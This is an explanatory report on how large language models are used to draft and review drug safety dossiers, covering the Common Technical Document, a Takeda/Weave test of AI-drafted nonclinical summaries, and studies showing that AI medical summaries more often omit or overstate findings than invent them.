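# Language models in writing and reviewing safety submissions to regulators

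## What a safety dossier is and how errors can enter it

A company that wants to sell a new medicine must first show a regulator that the medicine works, that its risks are acceptable and that the factory can make it reliably. The set of documents it submits to show this is called a dossier. Dossiers run to many thousands of pages, and much of their text summarizes what other parts already contain. This makes them an obvious use for large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn to predict text and can draft, summarize and answer questions. Applicants, the companies that submit dossiers, have begun to use LLMs to help write them. The drug maker Takeda, for example, has tested AI-drafted summaries for a drug application. Agencies also use LLMs to help read dossiers, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave its staff an LLM assistant called Elsa in June 2025.

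A wrong sentence in a dossier can lead to a wrong dose or a missing warning if the reviewer doesn't catch it. The reviewer is the agency scientist who examines the dossier (European agencies say "assessor"). The chance of catching the error depends on where it appears in the dossier and how far the reviewer traces it back towards the original data.

### The layers of the dossier

Drug dossiers in the United States, Europe and Japan share a format, the Common Technical Document. Before it existed, each region had its own rules for organizing reports and summaries, so companies compiled a different dossier for each. The rules for the safety part, which covers tests in animals and cells, are in the FDA (2001) guidance *M4S: The CTD – Safety*. They are still in force, and the European Medicines Agency's web page *ICH M4S Common technical document for the registration of pharmaceuticals* lists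 them as the current version.

The format has five modules. Module 1 holds the documents specific to each region, including the proposed product label, which tells doctors how to use the drug and what to watch for. Module 3 covers manufacturing quality. Module 4 contains reports of laboratory and animal studies, which regulators call nonclinical, and Module 5 contains reports of studies in people. Module 2 summarizes Modules 3 to 5.

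The most detailed safety evidence is the records of individual animals, such as one rat's weight in week six or a pathologist's note on its liver. These belong in the study report or its appendix. In Module 2, the applicant condenses all the nonclinical studies into written summaries and tables. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a "comprehensive, factual synopsis" here and recommends that the three written summaries (on the drug's effects, its passage through the body and its toxicity) together stay within 100 to 150 pages. A summary at the front, generally no more than six pages long, covers the main toxicology findings.

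The nonclinical overview, about 30 pages long, sits above the summaries. In it, the applicant interprets the animal findings and explains what they mean for patients, how they fit with the clinical results, and what they imply for safe use and therefore for the label. Both the summaries and the overview should cite the tables by table number and study number, so that a reader can trace a claim back to the report it came from.

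### One finding on its way to the label

*Hurdles and signposts on the road to virtual control groups* describes the simple design of the standard toxicity study. Laboratory staff give groups of animals different doses of a substance, take measurements, examine tissues under the microscope, and compare each dose group statistically with a control group. The main result carried into the dossier's summaries is the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which the study found no harmful effect of the substance.

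Suppose, with invented numbers, that three groups of 20 rats receive 10, 30 or 100 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight a day, and a fourth group of 20 serves as the control. The pathologist finds dying liver cells in no rats in the control or low-dose groups, 3 in the middle-dose group and 14 in the high-dose group. The NOAEL is 10 if the three middle-dose cases count as harm from the drug, and 30 if they don't. Suppose also that rats at 10 have four times as much drug in their blood as a patient on the highest recommended dose, and rats at 30 have twelve times as much. The overview should discuss this comparison, and the applicant will report a safety margin of either 4 or 12, depending on how the three cases were interpreted.

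Whether a finding counts towards the NOAEL is a matter of judgement. *How important are concurrent vehicle control groups*, a study of toxicity tests in monkeys, sorts findings into four classes. Only adverse effects of the drug count. The other three classes are non-adverse effects of the drug, effects of the procedure or the carrier fluid, and incidental findings with no toxicological relevance. Toxicologists also look at control animals from earlier studies, and a value inside that historical range looks less like a drug effect. Competent people can get this wrong without any AI. In *The Extended Statistical Analysis of Toxicity Tests Using Standardised Effect Sizes (SESs)*, a reanalysis of published papers, four of seven NOAELs came out too high, though seven studies are too few to tell how common the problem is.

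The study report lists the three rats individually. The applicant may describe "nonpivotal" studies in less detail in the written summary, so if this was a supporting study, the summary can leave the rats out without breaking a rule. The wording can also change, from "liver cell death at 30 and above" to "liver cell death at 100". The overview may then describe the finding as "minimal liver changes at exposures well above those in patients", which could be a fair reading of the data or a way of playing it down. When someone drafts the label, the remaining question is whether it should advise doctors to test liver function. If the label omits that advice, a doctor reading it cannot tell that the question ever came up.

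Along with the finding, the applicant should also comment on whether the laboratory followed good laboratory practice (GLP), in both the toxicology summary and the overview. GLP is a set of quality rules for how a laboratory plans, performs, records and archives a safety study, with a quality-assurance unit that inspects the work independently. Compliance gives a reviewer some reason to trust that the numbers in the study report match what happened to the animals. But GLP doesn't cover what the applicant later writes about the study. The accuracy of the Module 2 sentence depends on the applicant's own checks, and companies would like an LLM to write this kind of sentence.

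### How far down reviewers read

FDA toxicologists read far beyond the summaries in Module 2. For applications to begin human trials, they mainly evaluate the study reports in Module 4, according to *Nonclinical regulatory considerations for investigational new drug applications*, and reports of safety studies should include the individual animal data. In the template in FDA's *Pharmacology/Toxicology Review Format* (2001), the reviewer records each toxicology study's laboratory, GLP status, whether there is a quality-assurance report, and the purity of the drug batch, then the results from deaths to microscopic tissue findings. A reviewer filling in this template would come across the three rats. However, the template also includes a standing disclaimer that tables and graphs come from the applicant's submission unless the reviewer states otherwise.

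FDA reviewers can also redo an applicant's counts. Since December 2016 the agency's drug center has required animal data in a standard electronic format called SEND, and it holds more than 10,000 such datasets, according to *sendigR*, a paper on software for analyzing them. For clinical data, *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, a page from an older FDA handbook, describes reanalysis as a likely part of any review. A medical reviewer might test whether the drug works in a group of patients that the applicant never analyzed separately, and pass any discrepancy to a statistician. According to an older workshop report from the National Academies, clinical and statistical reviewers often spent half or more of their review time assessing whether the data were valid.

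The FDA does not always do this. The handbook page *Pharmacology/Toxicology Review* explains that in an application to start human trials, a summary report on the drug's pharmacology is usually enough, without individual animal records or study results. Reviewers have told the FDA that they want to spend more time on critical thinking and less on formatting, editing and data mining, which partly explains the appeal of an AI assistant.

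European assessors depend more on what the applicant has written. EMA's *Information about the raw data proof-of-concept pilot for industry* (2022) acknowledges that they work mainly from clinical summaries and study reports, in a form that does not let them break the figures down further. EU law lets the agency's medicines committee demand patient-level data, but applicants do not routinely send it. Submitting electronic animal data is also voluntary, under an open-ended trial described in EMA's *Standard for exchange of non-clinical data (SEND)*.

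EMA has been testing whether raw data would help. In a survey after the first five procedures of a pilot with patient-level data, 83% of respondents saw added value in at least one area, including insights "not apparent in summarised data", according to EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*. The survey recorded participants' opinions and did not count errors caught. It also found that European agencies were short of people who could do the analyses. The European Commission has proposed requiring applicants to submit clinical study data systematically with every new application. Even if the final text kept this requirement, the new legislation applies only from 2028, according to the timeline in EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*.

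EMA's *Revamp pilot report* (2026) provides the best measurement of how much of an applicant's wording can appear in an assessor's report. In 11 applications, EMA let the applicants fill in the factual sections of the assessors' reports, then compared their text with the final version. The median share kept word for word was 70% for toxicology and 64% for clinical safety. High retention need not mean weak checking, since correct text needs no changes, and most assessors saw no time saving from the pre-filled text because they spent so long verifying it. Assessors added missing information, cut promotional language and in some cases rebuilt clinical safety sections because the applicant had used the wrong data set. Most applicants had reused text from their Module 2 overviews, which put interpretation in sections meant for facts. EMA says that assessors' routine work also involves a large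 amount of copying. A false sentence in Module 2 can therefore end up in the regulator's own report if the assessor does not check it against the underlying study.

### What a language model can get wrong

It is hard to tell how many dossiers already contain text by an LLM, because the figures in circulation for AI in submissions don't count those dossiers separately. A former FDA official, Tala Fakhouri, said the FDA's drug center had received over 800 submissions with AI components since 2016, as Eglovitch (2025) reported in *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity on its approach to AI*. Two months earlier an FDA official had said more than 1,000, according to Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA officials*, and FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* gives over 500 for 2016 to 2023. These totals are inconsistent, and they mostly concern AI that helps to produce evidence by selecting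 patients for trials, predicting outcomes, modeling how a drug behaves in the body, or monitoring safety after launch. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 likewise deals with AI that produces information or data for the agency's decisions, and Fakhouri said that regulatory authoring falls outside it.

An LLM writes by computing a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word from all the text so far, picking one, and repeating. If the text so far is "In the 13-week rat study the NOAEL was", the sentence needs a number next. A model that has not been given the study report will often supply a number typical of such sentences. The procedure itself does not check that number against the study, and because it produces true and false sentences in the same way, the false ones read just as well. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) traces such errors to gaps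 and biases in the training data, to the training itself, and to the moment of writing, when an ambiguous request or the method of picking words can lead to a wrong output.

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a set of documents for passages that match the question and gives them to the model to answer from, ideally with a reference for each claim. This helps a good deal to prevent invented claims, because the model has the real number and a person can check the reference. It helps less with other errors. The search may return a superseded draft, or a mouse study when the question was about rats. The model may also misreport the right passage. And the search can leave out important findings that nobody asked about, as when a search for liver findings does not return a report of convulsions.

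The errors that matter in a dossier fall into four kinds, which require different checks to find. Fabrication is content the model invented. If a summary cites a study that does not exist, a clerk or a simple program can detect this by checking the table of contents of Module 4, without knowing any toxicology. An invented result under a real study number is harder to detect, because someone has to open the study.

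Distortion means that the text misreports a real source, for example by giving a NOAEL of 30 when the study report gives 10. A careful reader of the text alone will notice if the summary and the overview give different figures. If the wrong figure appears throughout, the reader can find the error only by checking the study report.

Emphasis can be misplaced even when every statement is true and nothing is missing. For example, the liver finding might appear in a subordinate clause on page 90 while the reassuring results open the section. Readers can recognize promotional wording from the text alone, as EMA's assessors did when they struck it out, but they need the data to judge how much prominence the liver finding deserved.

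Omission is the hardest error to catch from the text. A summary can leave out an important finding from its source even when every reference and number in it is correct. Human authors leave out findings too, and noticing this can require an analysis of the underlying data. *Experts recommend increased visibility for regulatory analysis of primary clinical trial data* (Craven, 2025) describes how researchers at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences compared journal articles on three cancer drugs with the FDA's own analyses of the trial data. The comparison covered published papers rather than dossier summaries, and the drugs were chosen because the FDA had publicly raised concerns, so it cannot show how often omissions occur. For olaparib, a prostate cancer treatment, the FDA's analysis suggested that patients without a variant in the BRCA genes might have worse outcomes. Readers of the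 published report could not have seen this. The FDA restricted the approval to patients with such a variant.

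## Takeda's test of AI-drafted summaries for a drug application

Before a company can test a new drug in people in the United States, it must send the FDA an investigational new drug application (IND). The safety case in an IND rests largely on animal studies, and writers must condense the study reports into the written summaries of Module 2. In September 2025, scientists at Takeda and at Weave, a software company in San Francisco, published a test of whether an LLM could write the first drafts of these summaries. They tested AutoIND, which Weave sells. Drug companies' accounts of AI drafting mostly report the hours saved, but the Takeda and Weave scientists also had the drafts graded by category and described the mistakes in them.

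### How AutoIND writes a summary

AutoIND extracts text from the full study reports in Module 4 and sorts it by dossier section. For example, text from a 13-week rat study goes to the toxicology summary, and text from a study of how the liver breaks down the drug goes to the summary of how the drug moves through the body. The system then gives the model this material with prompts, which are written instructions on what to take from a report and how to set it out. The developers had tuned the prompts on sample reports but did not train the model itself on Takeda's data. The model then writes the text section by section, and a human writer takes over.

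Weave restricts the model to the uploaded documents to prevent hallucinations, according to The Scientist's *IND Applications Are Tedious. Can AI Help?* As with other retrieval systems, this does less to prevent omissions. If the prompts for toxicity studies don't include a certain item, the model may well omit it from the summary of every such study.

### Fast drafts with weak toxicology sections

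The team used two Takeda INDs that the FDA had already cleared. The first contained 61 study reports with 18,870 pages, and AutoIND drafted the three written summaries in 3.7 hours. The second had 58 reports with 11,425 pages and took 2.6 hours. Both took less than four minutes per report. The team estimated that drafting by hand would take about 100 hours, so by that estimate AutoIND cut drafting time by roughly 97%.

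A specialist in regulatory writing then graded the drafts in seven categories: correctness, completeness, conciseness, consistency, clarity, redundancy and emphasis. Each category had several criteria, each scored from 0 to 3 points, and the team converted the points into a percentage of the maximum. A draft that scored 100% would have been ready to submit.

| Score | First application | Second application |
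|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 69.6% | 77.9% |
| Correctness | above 89% | above 89% |
| Completeness, toxicology summary | 32% | 59% |
| Emphasis, toxicology summary | 6.7% | 37% |

The model's writing was mostly accurate, but it left out important information and emphasized the wrong points. These problems were severe in the toxicology summary, the part a reviewer most needs for judging safety. That summary scored 6.7% for emphasis, an average of 0.2 points out of 3 on those criteria. The application's overall score, close to 70%, obscures this weakness.

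Some of the mistakes were distortions. In several places the model assigned a NOAEL to an in-vitro study, which is done on cells or tissue in a dish. Such a study uses no animals, so the number is meaningless, although it looks like any other NOAEL on the page. A toxicologist would spot the error at once, but someone copying NOAELs into a table without opening the studies might miss it.

The omissions are harder to see. In the expert analysis that accompanies the scores, 35% of the documents lacked essential elements of the study design. Some summaries gave results for the dosed animals but not for the controls, so readers could not verify the claimed relation between dose and effect. The drafts also used vague phrases such as "at higher doses" where a human writer would have given the number. In the earlier example of the rats with dying liver cells, that phrase would fit both the reading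 that puts the NOAEL at 10 and the one that puts it at 30.

Yet the drafts were three to five times as long as documents by expert writers. Much of the extra text described methods, including recipes for buffer solutions, and often repeated them. More than 60% of the comments on emphasis were about long descriptions of methods paired with thin descriptions of results. If an expert's version ran to 100 pages, the lower end of the FDA's recommended range, the draft would run to 300 or more, and someone who read it all might understandably assume that nothing was missing.

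The expert analysis also contains 156 comments on clarity. About a third were about structure, such as results that came before the methods. Another 28% were about language, including a dozen sentences that opened with "The study aimed to evaluate", and 15% were about technical matters such as the formatting of units. These flaws take an editor time to fix, but an editor can spot them without opening a study report.

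### The claim that there were no critical errors

The team reported that the drafts contained no critical regulatory errors. It defined a critical error as any misrepresentation or omission likely to change how a regulator interprets the data, and gave as examples an incorrect NOAEL and the omission of the mandatory dose-formulation analysis from a GLP study. But the team also reported in the paper's discussion that the drafts omitted that analysis in every case.

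Dose-formulation analysis checks whether the animals received the intended dose. Laboratory staff usually mix the drug into a liquid or feed, where it can settle, break down or spread unevenly, so they measure how much the mixture contains. If the mixture for the middle-dose group held only half the intended amount, the rats listed at 30 milligrams would have received 15, and a NOAEL of 30 would be twice the dose the study had shown to be harmless. If the summary doesn't mention the analysis, a reviewer cannot tell from it whether the stated doses are right.

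The paper's discussion and limitations sections do not reconcile the two statements. The closest they come is a remark that no single error would necessarily compromise regulatory acceptance, although all of them together would require an expert to step in. The team may have reasoned that an omission is critical only if it is likely to mislead the regulator, and that an FDA toxicologist would find the analysis in the study report, which FDA toxicologists usually open. But that reasoning makes the draft's safety depend on someone else catching the gap, and the team's definition lists this omission without any such condition.

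Alternatively, the two statements may come from separate pieces of work. The grader filled in the scorecard, while the finding about dose formulation comes from the detailed expert analysis. The team concedes that this analysis revealed faults the scores may not fully reflect. They may not have gone back to correct the count of critical errors.

The NOAELs for in-vitro studies raise the same question, since an incorrect NOAEL is the other example in the definition. The claim may mean only that the grader found no wrong NOAEL for an animal study, which would be a good result. The drafts did contain omissions that the team had called critical.

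An omission that occurs every time is easy to fix, because the cause is probably the instructions or the template. The team suggests adding mandatory fields for the software to fill in. A simple program could then reject any summary of a GLP study that lacked a dose-formulation result. These fields would not catch the omission of an unexpected finding, such as convulsions in two dogs, because they cover only items that someone thought to list in advance.

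### How far the figures can be trusted

The 97% time saving compares AutoIND's recorded hours with an estimate of 100 hours for human writers, whom nobody timed. The estimate rests on the experience of regulatory writers with at least six years in the job. It could be well off and the machine would still be much faster at producing a first draft. The more serious gap is that the team did not measure how long a writer then needed to cut the draft to a third of its length, reorder it and find what was missing. The team estimated that 70 to 80% of cases needed shortening and 60 to 70% needed reordering.

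McMahon, an AutoIND customer, told The Scientist of spending only an hour on each draft before passing it to consultants, who did not know how it had been written and asked only for changes of style. That is encouraging, but any consultants who read a draft without the study reports would have been unlikely to notice an omission. Brandon Rice, Weave's chief executive, stressed in the same article that companies must still verify all the data, which makes refinement the most time-consuming stage.

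The quality scores depend on a single grader. The paper says this person was blinded, but also that the drafts were immediately identifiable as AI-generated, so the blinding may have had little effect. The team did not have human first drafts graded on the same scorecard, so it is unclear how much worse the system was than a person. People also make mistakes in these documents. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*, a July 2026 paper on automated checking, cites late corrections in documents for the FDA's cancer advisory committees as evidence that wrong sums and denominators can get through the existing checks.

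The examples in that paper come from clinical statistics, so they show that human checking is fallible without supplying a baseline for toxicology summaries.

Both companies also had an interest in the outcome. They jointly paid for the study, and their authors own shares in their respective companies. Another author, a consultant with shares in neither company, did the expert analysis, which may be why it is so much harsher than the abstract. The two applications came from one company and covered the same therapeutic area and type of drug. The model dated from 2024. The FDA had already cleared the human-written versions, so nobody submitted the AI drafts, and the study cannot show whether a reviewer would have caught the gaps.

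Later publicity attributes two figures to the study that are not in the paper's text. Weave Bio (2026), announcing in September that Takeda would use the platform in 14 active drug programs, said the study had found about 95% "faithfulness" to the source data. Pennic (2026), in *Weave Bio and Takeda Deploy AI Regulatory Automation Across 14 Global Programs*, said it had found a 60% cut in overall preparation time. The study could not have measured that cut because it timed only first drafts.

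The announcement reports new results from a related task, drafting answers to regulators' questions. Across more than 100 questions, Weave Bio found no errors in the data the system extracted. The answers had an average quality score of 68%, against a goal of 50 to 70%. With a goal that low, the company evidently expects its staff to rewrite a good part of each answer. As in the AutoIND study, the system was better at copying data correctly than at producing a finished text.

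### Whether newer systems leave out less

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the AutoIND test on a 2026 model using the same 119 reports and scorecard. Current models are much better than those of 2024 at working through long documents, so the toxicology scores probably understate what a system built today could do. The newer evaluations cover other kinds of documents, and most come from companies that sell or use the tools.

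The most informative study is *A Sentence-Level Assessment Framework for Evaluating AI-Generated Study Summaries*, which Viji Queen, Alisha and colleagues presented at a conference in Vienna in November 2026. They work for MadeAI and tested the company's own product. They had it summarize 38 published clinical studies, then compared 180 of its sentences with what experts had written about the same studies in clinical overviews, the Module 2 documents that interpret the trials in people. Each sentence could earn up to seven points, and the average was 6.12, or 87.4%.

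Completeness again scored lowest, averaging 1.47 points out of 2, compared with 1.69 for accuracy and 1.96 for relevance. Viji Queen and colleagues found critical inaccuracies in 13 sentences (7.2%) and critical omissions in 16 (8.9%). At those rates, a 20-sentence summary would contain more than one of each on average. The errors most often concerned subgroup analyses, subtle safety findings and the interpretation of outcomes in context. A subgroup analysis led the FDA to restrict the approval of olaparib. The omission count may be too low, because grading the sentences a model wrote can miss a finding that none of them mentions.

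This result does not show that omissions have fallen since the AutoIND study, because a ten-page journal article is a far easier source than a 300-page toxicity report and the two teams scored different things. A vendor testing its own tool in late 2026 still found important omissions, and found them more often than important inaccuracies. Similarly, in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians who did not know who wrote each summary rated the AI versions about as correct as the doctors' versions but less complete.

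Academic researchers have tested AI drafting on a related document, the consent form that explains a trial to prospective participants. In *InformGen*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a drafting tool for these forms and a test set from 900 clinical trials. With manual intervention, the tool's drafts reached more than 90% factual accuracy in a study with five annotators, while plain GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, reached 57 to 82%. Because the tool's score includes human corrections, the comparison doesn't show how accurate its drafts were without them. It does suggest that the setup around a model can matter as much as the choice of model.

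Merck, the US drug maker, and the consultancy McKinsey built a system that drafts clinical study reports, the full accounts of trials in people that go into Module 5. In an undated article on its website, McKinsey reports that the number of errors in drafts fell by 50% and that Merck has submitted the first reports written this way. The article doesn't give the number of errors before or after. It lists errors in data, messaging, citations, terminology and typography, but not omissions, unless "messaging" includes them.

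*AI-Assisted RWE Study Design and Reporting* (November 2026) favourably evaluates a product that drafts protocols and study reports for research on data from routine care. The evaluation relies on ratings by a small number of users, and its co-authors include employees of Takeda, Novo Nordisk and Sanofi. User ratings are a poor way to find omissions, because a user who has not checked the source will rate a fluent draft with a gap much like a complete one.

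Automatic scores can also miss errors. *Using large language models for safety-related table summarization in clinical study reports* describes a 2023 project in which a team gave a small model extra training in summarizing safety tables. Its automatic scores rose, but it also produced hallucinations. Grading a single draft cannot show whether a model's output is repeatable. *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment*, a case study from September 2026, reports that outputs varied when researchers used mainly ChatGPT to work out a safe daily exposure to a chemical.

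Some of the newer work gives more useful estimates of time saved because it includes the checking. Viji Queen and colleagues measured a saving of 95.7% for the first version of a summary, close to AutoIND's figure, but only 47.8% once a reviewer had validated it. At Merck, according to McKinsey, the average time for a first draft that people had fully reviewed fell from 180 hours to 80, a saving of 56%, although the software itself needs about five minutes. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small randomized trial with doctors in Kyoto, those who corrected AI drafts saved no significant time on discharge summaries and took longer over referrals. For dossiers, a saving of about half is therefore more realistic than 97%. That is still large, but a company under pressure to file could save most of the remaining time by skimping on the review.

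### How many applicants draft with AI

EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) lists uses of AI that companies raised in meetings with the agency. An entry for 2024 concerns generative AI that helps draft regulatory documents. The entry for 2025 is broader and covers submissions, technical documentation and answers to queries. EMA keeps the names of the tools confidential and doesn't say how many companies or dossiers were involved. The phrase "used or explored" could include both companies that regularly file AI-drafted text and those that have tried it only once.

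*Potential to performance* (2025) reports a survey of more than 660 people in 60 countries by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society and the consultancy PwC. Of the respondents, 45% said they were investing in AI for regulatory work. Among organizations that had adopted it, 50% used it for drafting or quality control of the electronic Common Technical Document, and 49% for handling questions from health authorities. If the respondents who were investing in AI are the same ones whose organizations had adopted it, a little over a fifth of all respondents worked somewhere that used AI to draft or check dossiers. Only 17% described their use of AI as fully implemented, while 44% called it a pilot or proof of concept. The respondents also included makers of medical devices and staff of regulatory agencies, so the share among drug applicants could be higher or lower.

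Individual companies describe more advanced use, but outsiders have not checked their accounts. Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic, drafts clinical study reports with a system called NovoScribe, which combines retrieval with passages that its experts have approved in advance. Anthropic, which supplies the model, says in a customer story that the system cut the time from "10+ weeks to 10 minutes" (*Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude*). The story mentions positive feedback from regulators but gives no error rates. Novo Nordisk aims to automate the production of whole Common Technical Documents, including the Module 2 summaries.

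John Dawber, a Novo Nordisk executive, said in May 2026 that AI had cut months from the time between a trial's last patient visit and the first filing, which used to be about a year and a half (Farhat, 2026, *Novo Nordisk Bets on AI to Cut Drug Launch Timelines by Two-Thirds*). A medical writer at Biogen said in RAPS's *Convergence* that writers there also use generative AI to help draft clinical study reports.

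The British medicines agency, MHRA, reported in *Use of AI for GXP inspection responses* (2026) that it had identified AI-generated material in what companies sent to its compliance teams after inspections. Recognizing AI text by its style will probably get harder as the drafts improve. Zach Weingarden of TrialAssure, a company active in AI for medical writing, argued in RAPS's article that applicants should be able to identify which parts of a document an AI wrote and a human reviewed. Keeping records of this would also make it possible to count AI-drafted dossiers, which neither EMA nor the survey has done.

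## Experiments on what AI summaries of medical evidence leave out

Takeda's test covered only two drug applications, but larger experiments on other medical texts had similar results. Clinicians and researchers have compared AI summaries of consultations, hospital records, journal articles and drug information with their sources. The summaries more often omitted relevant information than included invented information in the experiments that counted both.

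### How a true summary can hide a danger

In an invented trial, 1,200 patients receive a new drug and 1,200 receive a placebo. Of the treated patients, 18% have nausea. Two treated patients, and none of the controls, show a pattern called Hy's law, in which enzymes from damaged liver cells rise to more than three times the normal limit, bilirubin (a waste product that a healthy liver removes) rises to more than twice its limit, and doctors find no other cause.

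The usual rule is that about one patient in ten with this pattern goes on to severe liver injury. Two cases in 1,200 patients is 1 in 600, so the expected rate of severe injury is about 1 in 6,000. If 600,000 people later took the drug, about 100 would suffer it. The trial itself would probably contain no severe case, because two patients with a one-in-ten risk each have an 81% chance of both avoiding severe injury. An estimate from two cases is also very rough, since chance alone would allow a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 50,000.

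A model that summarizes the safety results might list adverse events by frequency, starting with nausea, headache and tiredness, and note that most were mild. The summary might then end before it reaches the two liver cases, which occurred in 0.17% of patients. Those cases are the finding most likely to change the label or stop the drug's development, but someone who checks every sentence of the summary against the trial report will find no mistake.

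Human authors also use frequency cut-offs. Some published psoriasis trials list only adverse events that affected more than 5% of patients, according to *Reporting of the harms from randomized controlled trials for psoriasis*. A model that works from such a paper cannot recover the omitted events.

### Counts of inventions and omissions

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, report one of the largest counts by clinicians of errors in AI-written medical notes. They were developing a product that writes doctors' notes, and had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of mock primary-care consultations. They tested 18 combinations of prompts and workflows, each on 25 transcripts. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior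 clinician settled their disagreements. An error was classed as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

The doctors found 191 unsupported sentences among the 12,999 in the notes (1.47%). Of these, 82 were fabrications and 56 reversed what someone had said in the consultation. They also found that the notes left out 1,712 relevant sentences of the 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%). Asgari and colleagues stress that 44% of the unsupported sentences were major, compared with 17% of the omissions. But there were far more omissions, so the notes contained 286 major omissions and 84 major unsupported sentences.

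Tests on hospital records had similar results. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on 147 AI summaries of patients' charts. Most comments were positive, but the physicians reported missing information in 46 cases and hallucinations in 5, according to Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) in *OmitEHR*. The hallucinations could still be serious. For example, one summary described a patient's "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve as "severe". The gap was smaller in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 emergency visits, where 47% of GPT-4's summaries had omissions and 42% had hallucinations. Individual errors in that study had a low potential for harm on average.

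These models are now old, but newer ones still omit information. In November 2026 Lin and colleagues published a test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, on the records of 25 hospital stays. Software proposed up to ten possible omissions for each summary, and two clinicians checked them against the full record. The two confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary. The standard was lenient, since only one clinician had to confirm an omission, but the count also excludes any omissions the software didn't propose.

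Reported error rates for AI summaries vary too widely to average into one figure. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* describes a review of 30 studies in which hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Only one of the 30 analyzed the risk to patients. Results also depend on the scoring method. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026) describes a fluent summary that called a patient's blood pressure normal on a day when the readings were abnormally high. The summary could have scored well on measures of text similarity because it covered the right subject and used the right terms, but a check of each abnormal event caught the error.

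A finding's position in the source may slightly affect whether a summary includes it. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that summaries of product reviews and news resembled the beginning of their source slightly more than the middle or end. Trial reports usually put safety results after efficacy results, but the measured difference is too small to explain many omissions.

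### Conclusions broader than the evidence

A summary can also leave out the limits of a finding. Suppose a trial found that a drug lowered blood sugar in a certain group of teenagers over 26 weeks. The summary "The drug lowers blood sugar in teenagers" omits the trial's length and the specific group, and turns one trial's result into a general claim.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for three changes: a quantified claim becoming a sweeping one, the past tense becoming the present, and a description becoming a recommendation. The table gives the share of newer models' summaries of 100 medical abstracts that contained at least one of these changes, first with a simple request for a summary and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

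| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in every model tested this way except Claude. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, helped considerably.

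Many of these changes are harmless. A switch from "was associated" to "is associated" may be fair if the evidence is strong. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified or how much harm they could do. Other changes affect safety directly. One abstract concluded that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at two stated doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks in young people on certain treatments. Llama's summary called it an "effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes, although the quoted conclusion had not mentioned safety.

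Later models still tend to overstate findings. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 preferred sweeping present-tense claims for reporting science, while the people in the study disliked them. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-5 often inflated the strength of medical evidence. When asked whether shoulder blade surgery helps people with muscular dystrophy, it answered "yes" instead of "no evidence", even though its response noted that there were no randomized trials.

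*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) is the most recent test and, although not medical, includes GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of autumn 2026. It used 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. When asked for a judgement, Astra correctly classed 98% of them as unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers made this clear. The other answers tended to overstate what related papers had established. All six frontier systems had a similar gap, ranging from 30 to 90 percentage points, and across 22 models the more capable ones tended to have larger gaps. Better models may therefore not fix the problem by themselves, even when they can identify the overstatement on request.

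### Drug labels and trial safety data

Drug labels are closer to what regulators read. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) compared how often texts name the diseases a drug treats with how often they name its contraindications, the conditions in which a patient must not take it. For 574 drugs, Wikipedia and abstracts of medical papers together named 29% of the sampled uses but 16% of the contraindications. FDA labels covered both about equally.

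Rayeed and colleagues found the same gap in the models they tested, five sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy on uses rose by 18.3 percentage points, while accuracy on contraindications rose by only 5.0 points and stayed close to guessing. Even the largest was small by current standards, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. But when the researchers supplied a passage that stated the contraindication, the models used it as well as they used a passage about benefits.

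A model that receives a whole document may still miss the relevant part. For *FDARxBench*, Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) worked with FDA staff who assess generic drugs, and used a model to generate 17,223 questions about 700 real drug labels. GPT-5.2 correctly answered 54% of questions about a single section and 42% of those that required two sections when given the whole label, compared with 82% and 81% when given only the relevant passages. Claude Opus did about as well as GPT-5.2 on whole labels. Accuracy fell as labels got longer.

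The true accuracy may be higher, because the reference answers came from short extracts, so a fuller correct answer could count as wrong. The test also provides little evidence about accuracy on toxicology questions. The selection criteria ruled out a question about whether a drug causes cancer in mice, because it mattered less for the label's intended use.

*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote 1,800 short summaries of 200 registered trials. One person graded 51 of them. Unsupported claims were the worst category, averaging 1.55 on a scale where 1 means a clear violation and 3 means none. Selective reporting scored 2.71, but this is weak evidence that the models would report harms, because the trial records they were given had no field for adverse events.

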